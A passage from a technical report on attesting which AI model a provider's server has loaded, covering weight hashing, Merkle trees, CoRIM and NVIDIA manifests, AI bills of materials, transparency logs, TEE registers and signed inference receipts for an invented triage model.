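| Four CPU cores, one file each, at the same speed per core | 5.6 to 11 GB/s | 36 to 72 seconds |
| GPU, best result in Gan and Ghodsi's tests | 90 GB/s | 4 to 5 seconds |

The last row extrapolates from a measurement on an 8.6 GB model to a model 46 times as large, so it is only a rough guide. Spoczynski and Melara give a more optimistic figure of less than a millisecond of delay per gigabyte. That would require a speed of over 1,000 GB per second, which is roughly ten times Gan and Ghodsi's best result and exceeds the memory bandwidth of the GPU in their main tests.

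Hashing may not be the slowest step. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB per second, so reading 400 GB from one drive takes nearly a minute, and four CPU cores could do much of the hashing in the meantime. When Provider A starts its server from a local drive, hashing on a GPU would therefore save little time. A GPU helps more when the weights arrive faster than 7 GB per second, or when the provider wants to check weights already in GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi want a check every time a model loads, and they cite the case of an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models.

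Spoczynski and Melara give a security reason for hashing the weights on the GPU. If the CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker could alter them in between. Hashing on the GPU removes that gap but makes it harder to compare the result with the auditor's published digest. The GPU holds tensors rather than files, so the auditor would need to publish a tensor-based digest alongside the file digests. Many inference engines also merge or rearrange tensors as they load them, so the digest must be computed before that step or account for it.

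Gan and Ghodsi also assume that whoever runs the check is honest. That assumption is reasonable when a hospital checks a model it has downloaded, but the hospital has no such assurance when Provider A runs the check. The hashing program would so have to run inside a TEE that covers the GPU, an extension that Gan and Ghodsi discuss but did not build. Spoczynski and Melara likewise say that hardware attestation of the check depends on future Intel hardware.

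### Checking part of a model

Some repositories offer the same model in several file formats, and a customer needs only one of them. CoSAI points out that a separate digest for each file lets the customer check just the files it will load. A single digest of all the files joined together doesn't allow this, because computing it requires every file.

Merkle trees make much smaller checks possible. Suppose a verifier has the trusted root for Triage-1's four files and wants to check only the third. It needs the file itself, the digest of the fourth file, and the combined digest of the first two. It computes

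H( H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H( H(F₃) ∥ h₄ ) )

and compares the result with the root. If the leaves are blocks of 8,192 bytes instead, 400 GB makes about 49 million leaves and 26 rounds of pairing. Checking one block then takes 26 digests of 32 bytes each, or 832 bytes in all. A flat list of digests for the same blocks would take up about 1.6 GB.

Checking only a random sample of blocks gives poor protection against a small, deliberate edit. If someone has altered a fraction p of the blocks, a sample of k blocks misses every alteration with a probability of about (1 − p)ᵏ. When 1% of the blocks differ, a sample of 1,000 misses them all about once in 23,000 attempts. A sample of that size would detect the substitution of an unrelated model almost at once, since nearly every block would differ. But if an attacker changed a single block, it would detect the change only about once in 49,000 attempts.

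Streaming is used to check a whole model that doesn't fit in one GPU's memory. Spoczynski and Melara's algorithm loads one chunk, records its digest, frees the memory and loads the next. It then builds a Merkle tree with the chunk digests as leaves, so the chunk size affects the root. If one operator chose 40 GB chunks to suit a particular GPU and another chose 20 GB chunks, they would get different roots for Triage-1, so the auditor would have to fix the chunk size in advance.

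Incremental verification saves work when a model changes. If the developer of Triage-1 corrects the third weight file, a manifest needs one new file digest and a new digest of the list. In the tree of small blocks, changing one block means recomputing one leaf and the 26 digests above it. Fine-tuning is further training that may adjust only some layers, and Gan and Ghodsi suggest using digests for each tensor to show that the layers a developer claims to have left alone are unchanged. For ResNet152, an image model with 932 tensors, the digests and their signature add only 0.11% to the size of the model.

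Gan and Ghodsi also describe lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together instead of pairing them in a tree. When a block changes, the developer updates the total by subtracting the old block's digest and adding the new one. Addition ignores order, so the developer must hash each block's position along with its contents. An attacker can look for altered blocks whose digests add up to the right total, so the sum must be much longer than an ordinary digest to give the same protection. Gan and Ghodsi use 64-byte sums.

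These savings depend on knowing which parts have changed. The developer knows because it made the changes, but a verifier that doubts Provider A can't confirm that three of the four files are the same as last month without hashing them again. Spoczynski and Melara propose reusing earlier results for unchanged parts, but warn that a stored result becomes out of date if someone modifies the weights after the check.

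## The manifest formats that carry reference values

The auditor of Triage-1 now has a list of values and a method for computing each digest. The verifier needs that list as a signed file that software can read, with each value tied to the part of the server it describes. CoRIM, the draft format by Birkholz and colleagues, is the most general way to write such a file, but it is elaborate, and the draft is about 160 pages long. The IETF's RATS group began the last call on the draft in October 2025, and three more revisions have followed, so details may still change.

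### The outer layer of a CoRIM

CoRIM files use CBOR, a binary encoding that holds the same kinds of data as JSON in less space. They use small integers in place of field names. The outermost structure has two required fields and four optional ones.

| Number | Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | id | Yes | A name that distinguishes this manifest from the issuer's others |
| 1 | tags | Yes | One or more inner documents, which hold the values |
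| 2 | dependent-rims | No | Addresses of related manifests or certificates |
| 3 | profile | No | The identifier of a document that defines extra fields and rules |
| 4 | rim-validity | No | An end date and, optionally, a start date |
| 5 | entities | No | The organisations that created or signed the manifest |

A verifier that doesn't recognise the profile must reject the whole manifest. It may ignore the addresses in dependent-rims, which are only advisory.

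Birkholz and colleagues define the validity period as the time for which the signer promises to maintain information about the manifest's status. If the period ends on 31 August, the signer should keep the manifest's status up to date until then, but the values could become unacceptable sooner.

The manifest's creator signs it with COSE, the signature format that goes with CBOR. The signed header names the signer and can give the signature its own validity period. Revision 12 allows several signatures on one manifest. Triage-1's developer and auditor could both sign the same manifest, or the auditor could sign it twice with different algorithms in case someone breaks one of them. A signer can also sign a digest of the manifest and store the manifest elsewhere, which might suit a company that wants to commit to its reference values without publishing them.

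### Tags and triples

The inner documents are called tags. A CoMID tag describes hardware or firmware modules, a CoSWID tag describes software, and a CoTL (concise tag list) tag lists the tags that are currently active.

An AI model fits none of these descriptions neatly. Its weights arrive as named files, like software, and CoSWID has fields for files and their digests. A CoMID is probably the safer choice for Triage-1, though, because every CoRIM verifier must be able to process reference values in a CoMID, while support for linking a CoMID to a CoSWID is only recommended. A CoMID can also hold settings and minimum versions.

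Each CoMID has an identifier and a version number. The version number counts corrections to the tag, not releases of the component. If the auditor mistyped the tokenizer's digest, it could reissue the tag as version 1 while Triage-1 stayed the same.

A CoMID's statements are called triples. Each one links a subject to an object, and the list it appears in shows how they are related. The subject is an environment, meaning a named part of the attester. The name can refer to a class (every server running Triage-1), an instance (one particular server) or a group. The object is usually a set of measurements, each with an optional key such as "tokenizer".

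| Triple | What it states | Example for Triage-1 | Verifier support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values | The measurements a correct component reports | Digests of the model files | Required |
| Endorsed values | Facts that the evidence does not contain | The processor has passed a security certification | Required |
| Conditional endorsement | Facts that apply if certain measurements match | The auditor approved this combination of engine and model | Required |
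| Conditional endorsement series | Different facts for different versions | Engine 1.0 has a known flaw and 2.0 does not | Recommended |
| Device identity and attestation keys | The keys that belong to a component | The key with which Provider A's TEE signs | Recommended |
| Domain membership | The parts that make up a larger component | The service consists of a TEE, an engine and a model | Recommended |
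| Trust dependency | The components on which another one relies | The model's digest relies on the software that computed it | Recommended |
| CoSWID link | The software tag that holds a component's values | The packages in Provider A's container image | Recommended |

The verifier accepts endorsed values on the endorser's authority, because the evidence has nothing to compare them with.

If the auditor accepts two builds of the inference engine, it has to write two reference records. It can't put both SHA-256 digests in one entry, because the format requires the digests in an entry to come from the same data, hashed with different algorithms. A reference record also covers only one environment, so it can't tie a particular engine to a particular chat template. A conditional endorsement can, because its conditions may span several environments. The auditor who tested four of the twelve possible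 combinations could write a conditional endorsement for each of the four.

CoTL tags help when several suppliers contribute values. The chip manufacturer, Provider A and the auditor might each send the verifier a CoRIM, and one of them could then issue a list that activates all the relevant tags at once. If any listed tag is missing, the verifier rejects the entire list. The verifier's owner decides whether to require such lists. If they aren't required, tags take effect as soon as they arrive.

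A working CoRIM can be much simpler than this. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a test in which researchers loaded a CoRIM with two CoMIDs into Veraison, an open-source verifier. One CoMID contained the attester's public key and the other a single SHA-256 digest. Veraison is also the main implementation of the CoRIM draft by Birkholz and colleagues. Michael Richardson, who shepherds the draft through the IETF process, wrote in August 2025 that nearly everyone implementing it was also one of its authors. He called the specification complex and thought another implementation would help.

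### A CoRIM for Triage-1

The example below replaces CBOR's integers with words and shortens the digests. As in the earlier hashing example, each file contains a single letter, here from a to g. The organisations, identifiers and profile are invented.

```
Signed by: Example Audit Ltd

id:            triage-1-approval
profile:       1.3.6.1.4.1.32473.1
rim-validity:  1 March 2026 to 31 August 2026
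entities:      Example Audit Ltd (manifest-creator)
tags:
  CoMID
    tag-identity:  example-audit-triage-1, version 0
    reference-triples:
      environment:
        class-id:  1.3.6.1.4.1.32473.2
        vendor:    Example Models
        model:     Triage-1
      measurements:
        weights-1       digest     sha-256 ca978112...
        weights-2       digest     sha-256 3e23e816...
        weights-3       digest     sha-256 2e7d2c03...
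        weights-4       digest     sha-256 18ac3e73...
        tokenizer       digest     sha-256 3f79bb7b...
        chat-template   digest     sha-256 252f10c8...
        system-prompt   digest     sha-256 cd0aa985...
        adapters        integer    0
        retrieval       integer    0
        tools           integer    0
        temperature     float      0.0
        max-tokens      int-range  1 to 1024
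```

The three zeros stand for the empty lists of adapters, retrieval sources and tools. A complete manifest would describe the inference engine and the safety filter as additional environments. The values for the CPU and GPU would come from their manufacturers' manifests.

### What a profile for AI models would have to define

The invented profile in the example has to define entries such as "tokenizer" and "temperature". The published profiles cover hardware. Deshpande and Fossati (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements*, define one for Arm's protected environments, and Glaze (2025), in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT*, does the same for AMD's protected virtual machines. Chinchilla and colleagues cover Intel hardware. There doesn't seem to be a published profile for AI models yet. One would have to settle at least these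 points:

- how to name a model's environment, and who assigns the identifiers
- the measurement key for each component, so that one auditor doesn't write "tokenizer" where another writes "vocab"
- the hashing scheme for the weights, including the layout of any list that the digest covers
- the type and unit of each setting
- how to state that a component is absent
- which keys sign the evidence, how the manifest represents them, and how they relate to the TEE

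CoRIM never matches an integer with a floating-point number. If the manifest gives the temperature as 0.0 and the server's evidence gives it as the integer 0, the comparison fails, so the profile has to specify one type for both.

Any change to a profile makes it a new profile with a new identifier. Adding a field for a new sampling setting, for example, means that verifiers that know only the old identifier must reject manifests written under the new one. This is a real burden because inference software changes quickly. A profile could reduce it by fixing a small set of core fields and providing a general mechanism for other settings.

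### NVIDIA's manifests

An older manifest format comes from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that publishes the specification for the TPM security chip. It builds on SWID tags, which are XML documents that identify software. CoSWID is the compact version of these tags. When a contributor to an IETF wiki queried NVIDIA's manifest service in April 2025, the manifests for GPU drivers, GPU firmware and switches used the TCG format. Only a network card, the ConnectX-7, used CoRIM. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, CoRIM now also covers the ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3.

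The wiki page describes one ConnectX-7 manifest, which covers a single firmware release and contains one CoMID with one reference triple. The triple's five measurements are a short configuration value and four SHA-512 digests. The manifest doesn't specify a profile, although the contributor thought it needed one. It also identifies the environment only by the vendor name "NVIDIA", so software that collected triples from several of the company's manifests couldn't determine from the triples alone which product each digest belonged to.

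The contributor also had to remove two outer wrappers before current tools could read the file, because revision 07 of the draft had dropped them from the format. NVIDIA still follows revision 06, from October 2024, and says this may change once the specification is final. A verifier for Triage-1 might therefore need to read an old CoRIM for the network card, a TCG manifest for the GPU and a current CoRIM for the model.

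NVIDIA (2026) tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value in the CoMID. This is reasonable for hardware values that vary harmlessly. For a model, the same rule would let an unlisted adapter pass verification, so the Triage-1 manifest includes explicit zeros.

NVIDIA's manifests can help show that Triage-1 runs on a sound GPU. The components NVIDIA lists for them don't include any models, so someone else has to supply the digests of the weights.

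### Documents that describe a model

Many documents about AI models contain few or no values that a verifier could compare with a server's report. A verifier could compare a digest of the weights, but not the name of a training dataset, because a running server can't measure what data its model was trained on.

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components, and it can mix reference values with descriptive information. The main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) gives a CycloneDX template for a model that predicts cancer risk. The template includes a SHA-256 digest for the model, which a verifier could match. It also names the training dataset and puts the batch size, numerical precision, hardware and lack of quantisation in one text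 string. Some of those settings could be reference values, but a verifier would need separate rules to read the string.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares its own list of security fields with CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0. CycloneDX has a counterpart for a list of SHA-256 digests covering every model file, but SPDX has no clear one. Neither has a clear counterpart for a signature bundle, a Merkle root over the model's directory or a separate digest of the configuration file.

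Even a well-formed bill of materials may be wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes generating these documents automatically from the metadata, configuration and model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The researchers checked that each file was valid JSON and had the expected CycloneDX fields. An error in a model card would pass both checks, and signing the document wouldn't correct it. *Position* (2026), which proposes a signed "AI Risk Manifest", distinguishes integrity from truthfulness. A signature shows that a reported test score hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the developer ran the test fairly.

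### Records of how a model was made

The in-toto framework produces a signed record, called a link file, for each step in creating a piece of software. The link file lists the digests of the step's materials (inputs) and products (outputs). A verifier can trace a file from one step to the next by matching digests, and check that the right party signed each record.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) describes a platform that combines in-toto with a bill of materials. A user submits a dataset, a model and training settings, but can't run any other code on the platform because it could falsify the record. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs. It then signs an in-toto link file and a CycloneDX bill of materials that refers to it. Anyone with the documents can use the platform to check them, compare a file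 with its recorded digest, or recheck all stored files.

Generating the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is 3% of the total time for the shortest job and 0.2% for the longest. But these tests used a small model and varied the number of passes over the data. Hashing and training would both take longer for a model as large as Triage-1.

Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to its files. Their security evaluation lists types of attack and the defences against each, but doesn't count how many attempts the platform caught. The platform can't detect a poisoned dataset that is in a valid format, supports only certain TensorFlow tasks, and signs everything with one key. It has no TEE, so outsiders have to trust whoever runs it.

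The record stops at the end of training. It could give the auditor of Triage-1 a digest of the weights that traces back to a particular training run. The verifier could use that digest as a reference value, but would still need evidence from Provider A's server to know whether the server had loaded those weights.

| Format | What it holds | What a verifier can do with it | What Triage-1 would still need |
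|---|---|---|---|
| CoRIM | Reference values, endorsements and keys | Compare evidence with it automatically | A profile for AI models |
| TCG manifest, as NVIDIA uses it for GPUs | Expected firmware and driver measurements | Check the GPU | Values for the model |
| OpenSSF model signature | A digest of every signed model file | Check files on disk, or take reference values from it | Values for hardware and run-time settings |
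| in-toto link file | Digests of a step's inputs and outputs | Trace a file back to the step that made it | The expected state of a running server |
| CycloneDX bill of materials | Components, descriptions and optional digests | Match any digests and look up components | Rules for comparing settings |
| SPDX bill of materials | Components and descriptions | Look up components | A clear place for a digest of every model file |

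### Who signs, and how a signer withdraws a value

NVIDIA's CoRIMs rely on a three-level chain of certificates. A single NVIDIA root authority signs a lower authority for each product, which certifies the key that signs the manifests. The ConnectX-7 signing certificate is valid for 15 years, from 2025 to 2039. The ConnectX-7 manifest gives the certificate's download address and digest. The wiki contributor thought it would be more practical to include the whole chain in the signature's header.

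A valid signature doesn't make the signer an authority on every component, so the verifier's policy should accept NVIDIA's key only for NVIDIA's firmware and the auditor's key only for Triage-1. CoRIM supports this by recording who is responsible for each claim.

Some reference values never appear in a public manifest. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which covers a system that serves proprietary models, requires the operator to register the digest of the virtual machine's image with a reference value service before the system may release decryption keys in production. Because the value stays private, outsiders can't see which image the operator approved.

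When a GPU driver or firmware version becomes unacceptable, NVIDIA can revoke the certificate used to sign its manifest. The verifier uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether the certificate has been revoked. If it has, the driver or firmware is no longer usable and the customer must switch to another version, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the verifier's output, which lists the certificate's status as good, revoked or unknown and includes a reason for any revocation. The output also shows whether the OCSP response contained the verifier's nonce, which confirms that the response is fresh.

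Revoking a certificate affects every manifest signed with its key. If one certificate covers many releases, as the ConnectX-7's appears to, NVIDIA can't revoke it to withdraw one bad release without withdrawing the good ones too. CoRIM allows more selective withdrawal. A new CoMID can declare that it replaces an old one, and verifiers must then disregard the old information. The issuer of a CoTL can also publish a new list that omits a tag, or a signer can let a manifest's validity period run out.

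Suppose the auditor discovers in May that Triage-1 underrates chest pain in some patients. The draft intends replacement tags for correcting errors, but the digests in Triage-1's manifest are still correct, so a replacement tag doesn't quite fit. The auditor could instead issue a new CoTL without the Triage-1 tag. This works only if the verifier requires such lists and its policy treats the newest one as final.

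The change also has to reach the verifier. If each list is valid for one day, a verifier that checks the dates will stop using the old list within a day, but the auditor has to renew the list daily. A list valid for a month could leave the flawed model in use for weeks. The same tradeoff applies to how long a client keeps a stored copy of a manifest. NVIDIA's service returned no caching instructions when the wiki contributor queried it, so each client had to set its own limit.

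### What a transparency log adds

An auditor could sign two different manifests for Triage-1 and show one to the hospital and the other to a regulator. Both signatures would be valid. A transparency log makes this easier to detect, because everyone can look for manifests in the same public record.

The IETF's general design for such logs is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, and appears in RFC 9943. It works as follows:

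1. The auditor signs a statement, which can be a manifest or a digest of one, and submits it to a transparency service.
2. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, for example to confirm that it accepts statements from this signer.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt.
4. The auditor distributes the statement and the receipt together.
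5. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms from the receipt that the statement is in the log.

The verifier can do this without contacting the service. If the log is a Merkle tree with a million entries, the proof in the receipt takes about 640 bytes. SCITT and CoRIM both use COSE signatures, so a CoRIM with one signature needs little adaptation.

The service doesn't test Triage-1 or recompute its digests, so the log can contain false statements. A receipt also doesn't show that a statement is still current. If the auditor withdraws its approval in May, the March manifest stays in the log and its receipt remains valid. The verifier has to look for a later entry or check the manifest's status some other way. A dishonest service could also show different versions of the log to different people, and outsiders would discover this only by comparing the versions they had seen.

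Apple runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop on a service called Private Cloud Compute. It publishes measurements of the service's software in an append-only transparency log and lets researchers inspect the software images. A user's device sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log. The log supplies the reference values, and the device is both verifier and relying party.

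Apple's commitment to let users verify everything from firmware to application code doesn't mention model weights. Users can therefore rely on it to verify the software that handles a request, but not to identify the model that answers it. This fits the service's main promise that nobody, including Apple, can read a user's data.

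## How a running system reports which model it loaded

The verifier can use the manifest for Triage-1 only if Provider A's server reports values to compare with it. A TEE measures the software it starts with, but the 400 GB of weights are usually loaded later, from a disk or over a network. Software inside the TEE therefore has to measure the weights, and the verifier needs a reason to trust that measurement.

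### From the launch image to the weights

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic hardware report as a signature:

σ = Sign( Hash(Code), nonce )

Code is the program running in the TEE. Nothing in the formula refers to a model. The model's digest comes in through the code, in a chain of steps. On Intel's TDX, the chain looks like this:

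1. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial memory and stores the result in a register called MRTD.
2. The start-up code measures each later stage, such as the operating system, before running it. It records these values in four further registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3.
3. The loader, which is the part of the serving software that reads the weights, copies them into protected memory and hashes them.
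4. The loader records the digest in one of the registers or puts it in a message that it signs.
5. The hardware signs the registers together with data that the software supplies, such as the verifier's nonce.

Software can't overwrite an RTMR. It can only extend it, which means replacing the old value with

new value = H( old value ∥ d ),

where d is the digest to record and H is SHA-384. If someone takes over the server after the loader has recorded Triage-1's digest, they can add further entries but can't remove that one. The server also sends a log of everything it recorded. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed register, so a false log entry causes a mismatch. Tsyrulnikov notes that container software commonly extends RTMR2 and the application itself extends RTMR3, which makes RTMR3 a natural place for a model's digest.

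A signed message is more flexible than a register because it can include, for example, the hashing scheme or a reference to one particular answer. But the hardware doesn't sign the message directly, so the verifier also has to check that the signing key belongs to software in the TEE.

With either method, a false loader could skip the hashing and report a digest copied from the auditor's public manifest. The register and the signed message would then both look correct. Measuring the loader with the rest of the software rules this out, because changing the loader changes MRTD or one of the RTMRs. But the measurement only identifies the loader's code. Someone still has to read the code to know that it hashes the weights it loads, which is one reason Provider A must give the auditor source code that reproduces the image.

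### When the weights go unmeasured

Suppose Provider A's start-up script downloads whatever file is at a certain address and passes it to the inference engine. The launch measurement is the same whether that file holds the approved weights, Provider B's 8-bit copy or a model trained to give dangerous advice. In each case, every signature verifies and every register matches its reference value, so the verifier can confirm only that the approved engine is running some model.

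Even a loader that hashes the weights can report the wrong model if it hashes the files on the host's disk and then reads them again to load them. Provider A controls the disk, so it could supply the approved files for the first read and different ones for the second. The loader therefore has to hash the same copy that it loads and keep that copy in protected memory. If the weights are in pickle format, the loader also has to record the digest before loading the file, because malicious code in the file could otherwise interfere with the record.

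Some inference engines can swap models or add adapters while they run. The register would still contain the digest of the model that the loader read at start-up, so the measured software has to reject these changes or extend the register again after each one.

Provider A could instead write the expected digest into the launch image and have the loader stop if the weights don't match it. The launch measurement would then identify the model, even though the weights aren't in the image. This needs no extra field in the evidence, but every new model version needs a new image with its own reference value.

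### The Entity Attestation Token

Each chip manufacturer has its own format for signed registers. Other information, such as which model is running, needs a format that verifiers from different suppliers can read. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., RFC 9711), a Proposed Standard from April 2025, defines one.

An EAT is a set of claims, each with a label and a value. The labels are numbers in the binary version, a CBOR Web Token, where the nonce is claim 10, and names in the text version, a JSON Web Token. The IETF standard defines claims for software manifests, measurements and the results of measurements, as well as for details such as a device's location and how many times it has started.

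Claim 266 holds submodules, which describe the parts of a larger system. The main token can include a part's claims directly, in which case the main token's signature covers them. It can also contain a separately signed token for the part, nested inside it, or only a digest of the part's claims, which are then sent separately.

As with CoRIM, a profile narrows the general EAT format for a particular use. Messous and colleagues point out that EAT has no claims specific to AI. Several drafts propose such claims, including their profile for AI agents and Tsyrulnikov's receipt.

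### A profile for AI agents

The profile by Messous and colleagues has three claims that identify a model.

| Claim | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ai-model-id | −75000 | A globally unique name, which the model's owner can base on its own web domain |
| ai-model-hash | −75001 | A digest of the stored weights and architecture |
| model-arch-digest | −75002 | A digest of the computational graph, the network of operations that the model performs |

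The name helps in finding the right manifest, but a server can report any name. The two digests can help explain a mismatch. If Provider A fine-tuned Triage-1 without altering its structure, the model digest would change and the architecture digest would stay the same.

Messous and colleagues recommend hashing the stored model file rather than the tensors in memory. They call for a canonical serialisation but don't define one, and no claim identifies the hashing scheme. Provider A and the auditor would have to agree separately on how to reduce Triage-1's four weight files to one digest.

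Submodules let the token describe several models in one system. Triage-1's service has two, because the safety filter has weights of its own. A simplified token could look like this, with the claim names in place of their numbers:

```
nonce:  a81f...
submods:
  tee-runtime
    submods:
      triage-service
        submods:
          triage-model
            ai-model-id:    urn:dev:example.com:triage-1
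            ai-model-hash:  [algorithm, digest]
          safety-filter
            ai-model-id:    urn:dev:example.com:filter-4
            ai-model-hash:  [algorithm, digest]
```

A lead verifier can pass each submodule to a specialist verifier, for example one for the TEE and another for the models. If any submodule fails, the lead verifier must reject the whole token unless the deployment's policy allows an exception.

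Some agents call a model through another company's API and can't hash its weights. The profile recommends that these agents report the model's name, which the verifier matches against an endorsement from the company that runs the model. The verifier then relies on that company's word, because nobody has measured the model.

The profile is less clear about who vouches for the model digest. Messous and colleagues want a trusted parent, such as the TEE, to report it instead of the agent. But in their example of a system with several owners, the submodule that contains the digest is signed with the operator's key. If Provider A kept that key on an ordinary computer, Provider A could sign any digest. The draft recommends tying claims to hardware "where available" but doesn't require it, so a verifier for Triage-1 would need its own rule about where the key must be kept.

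### How an algorithm number can break a match

Each digest in the agent profile comes with a number that identifies its hash function. These numbers are supposed to come from the *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* registry, kept by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), but two of the profile's three examples don't match it.

| Number | Meaning in the agent profile | Meaning in the registry | Digest length in the registry |
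|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | 32 bytes |
| −43 | Not mentioned | SHA-384 | 48 bytes |
| −44 | SHA-384 | SHA-512 | 64 bytes |
| −45 | SHA3-256 | SHAKE256 | 64 bytes |

The registry has no number at all for SHA3-256.

Suppose the auditor hashes Triage-1 with SHA-384 and labels the digest −43, following the registry. Provider A's engineers hash the same files with the same function but follow the profile and label the digest −44. The two 48-byte digests are identical. A verifier that compares only digests with the same algorithm number finds nothing to compare. A stricter verifier rejects the server's digest as malformed, because a SHA-512 digest should have 64 bytes. In both cases, the hospital's software rejects a server that is running the approved model.

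The error is unlikely to make a verifier accept the wrong model, since different hash functions practically never produce the same digest. But someone would still spend a day looking for a nonexistent change to the weights.

The profile's sample token uses −44 to label a 30-byte value, which is too short to be a SHA-384 or SHA-512 hash, so the sample doesn't show which function the number refers to. Until a new revision corrects the numbers, SHA-256 is the safe choice because the profile and the registry agree on it.

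### A receipt for one answer

The agent profile describes a system in general, while the Attested Inference Receipt covers one request and its response. After Triage-1 answers a patient, the software in Provider A's TEE signs a receipt, typically smaller than 1 KB. The receipt contains digests of the model, the patient's message and the answer, along with the TEE's register values and a digest of the platform's attestation document, which is the report that the hardware signed.

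Revision 02 defines 16 required claims and two optional ones, and supports two TEEs, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It allows only SHA-256 for the model's digest, which avoids the numbering problem. A program that checks a receipt must reject any claim it doesn't recognise, whereas software that reads ordinary EATs normally ignores unfamiliar claims. This prevents misunderstandings, but adding even one field, such as the temperature, requires a new version of the profile.

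A receipt is evidence, so a verifier still has to appraise it and issue a verdict in another format, such as EAR.

### Tying the signing key to the TEE

Anyone can generate a key and sign receipts with it. Provider A could do so on an ordinary server, claim to be running Triage-1, and include the digest of an attestation document from an unrelated TEE. The signature would verify and the document would be authentic, but nothing would link the signing key to that TEE.

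Key binding provides the connection. The software generates its signing key inside the TEE and puts the public half into data that the hardware signs. On Nitro, the public key goes into a field of the attestation document called user_data. On TDX, the available field, REPORTDATA, has exactly 64 bytes, which is the length of a SHA-512 digest. Tsyrulnikov gives one way to fill it:

REPORTDATA = SHA-512( label ∥ platform ∥ version ∥ connection key ∥ receipt key ∥ nonce ∥ platform evidence )

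The label marks the purpose of the digest, and the connection key secures the network link to the server. The last item is an optional digest of further evidence. The full rules also require a length before most fields. The verifier recomputes the digest from these values and rejects the attestation if the result differs from the signed field.

The software must use the receipt key only for receipts. Otherwise an attacker might pass off a signature the software made for another protocol as part of a receipt.

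Before a verifier treats a receipt as proof that the work happened in an attested TEE, it has several more checks to make:

- The attestation document must be authentic and must be the one whose digest is in the receipt. The same document must carry the key binding and the registers.
- Every register value in the receipt must equal the one in the document.
- The receipt must include the registers that identify the application. On TDX, RTMR2 and RTMR3 are optional, so Provider A could leave out exactly the ones that would reveal a different loader.
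- The register values must match the reference values, the firmware must be up to date, and debug mode must be off.
- The receipt must contain the verifier's nonce, or the verifier must keep a record of earlier receipts and refuse duplicates.

A verifier that skips these checks can still confirm the receipt's signature and layout, but it must not describe the result as proof of a TEE. All these guarantees depend on the TEE hardware measuring software correctly, isolating its memory and keeping its signing key secret.

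The only full implementation listed in revision 02 comes from Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, which describes it as a demonstration. It performs all the checks on Nitro. On TDX and on Google's Confidential Space, it uses one attestation document from start-up and another for the key binding, so Tsyrulnikov counts receipts from those platforms only as signed logs. The Nitro test ran on a server without a GPU, which would be far too slow for a model the size of Triage-1.

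A receipt can pass every check without showing when the answer was computed. The attestation document usually dates from when the software started, perhaps weeks before the patient's message, and the signature shows only that a key belonging to the attested software signed the receipt. A nonce from the hospital helps the hospital date the answer, because it knows when it sent the nonce. An investigator who reads the receipt a year later can't date the answer this way, and can't tell from the receipts alone whether any are missing. A transparency log could add an independent date to each receipt that someone submits.

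### Which claims the hospital can check

The signature on a receipt shows only that the software in the TEE generated the claims. Tsyrulnikov sorts the claims by how an outsider could confirm them.

- **Self-asserted:** nothing but the software's signature supports the claim. Twelve of the 18 claims are in this class.
- **Externally corroborable:** a party that already has the relevant data can compare it with the claim. There are four of these.
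- **Attestation-corroborable:** the claim can be confirmed from the platform's attestation document. There are two.

| Claim | Class | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Self-asserted | Nothing beyond reading them |
| Time of the answer | Self-asserted | Reject times that are implausible or too old |
| Processing time and peak memory | Self-asserted | Look for odd values |
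| Nonce | Externally corroborable | Compare it with the one it sent |
| Digests of the message and answer | Externally corroborable | Hash its own copies and compare |
| Model digest | Externally corroborable | Compare it with the auditor's value |
| Register values | Attestation-corroborable | Have the verifier compare them with the attestation document |
| Digest of the attestation document | Attestation-corroborable | Have the verifier obtain the document and hash it |

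A receipt can pass verification even if a self-asserted claim in it is wrong. The draft's sample receipt lists a peak memory use of 0 MB, which is impossible for a running model, but it still passes because that claim is only informational.

Another self-asserted claim gives the software's mode as either "production" or "evaluation". A verifier for a live service must reject "evaluation" but may not treat "production" as evidence that a server is trustworthy, since a dishonest server would also report "production". Tsyrulnikov recalls that earlier drafts of EAT let a device state its own security level. The RATS group removed that claim before publishing the standard because a device's statement about its own security doesn't prove that the device is secure.

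The model digest is in the same class as the digest of the patient's message, but a match proves less because the hospital has the message it sent and has never seen the weights in Provider A's memory. The hospital can confirm that the receipt contains the approved digest, but anyone can copy that digest from a public manifest. Tsyrulnikov states that the claim "does not by itself prove that the referenced model artifacts were loaded or executed". Proving that requires separately checking the attested software and how it loads the model, which again depends on the measured loader. Even then, the digest identifies the stored files, and the engine may have changed the weights after loading them.

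Similarly, the digests of the message and the answer show which text went in and which came out, but not that the model produced the answer from the message. Dishonest software could replace Triage-1's answer with its own and sign a receipt for the replacement.

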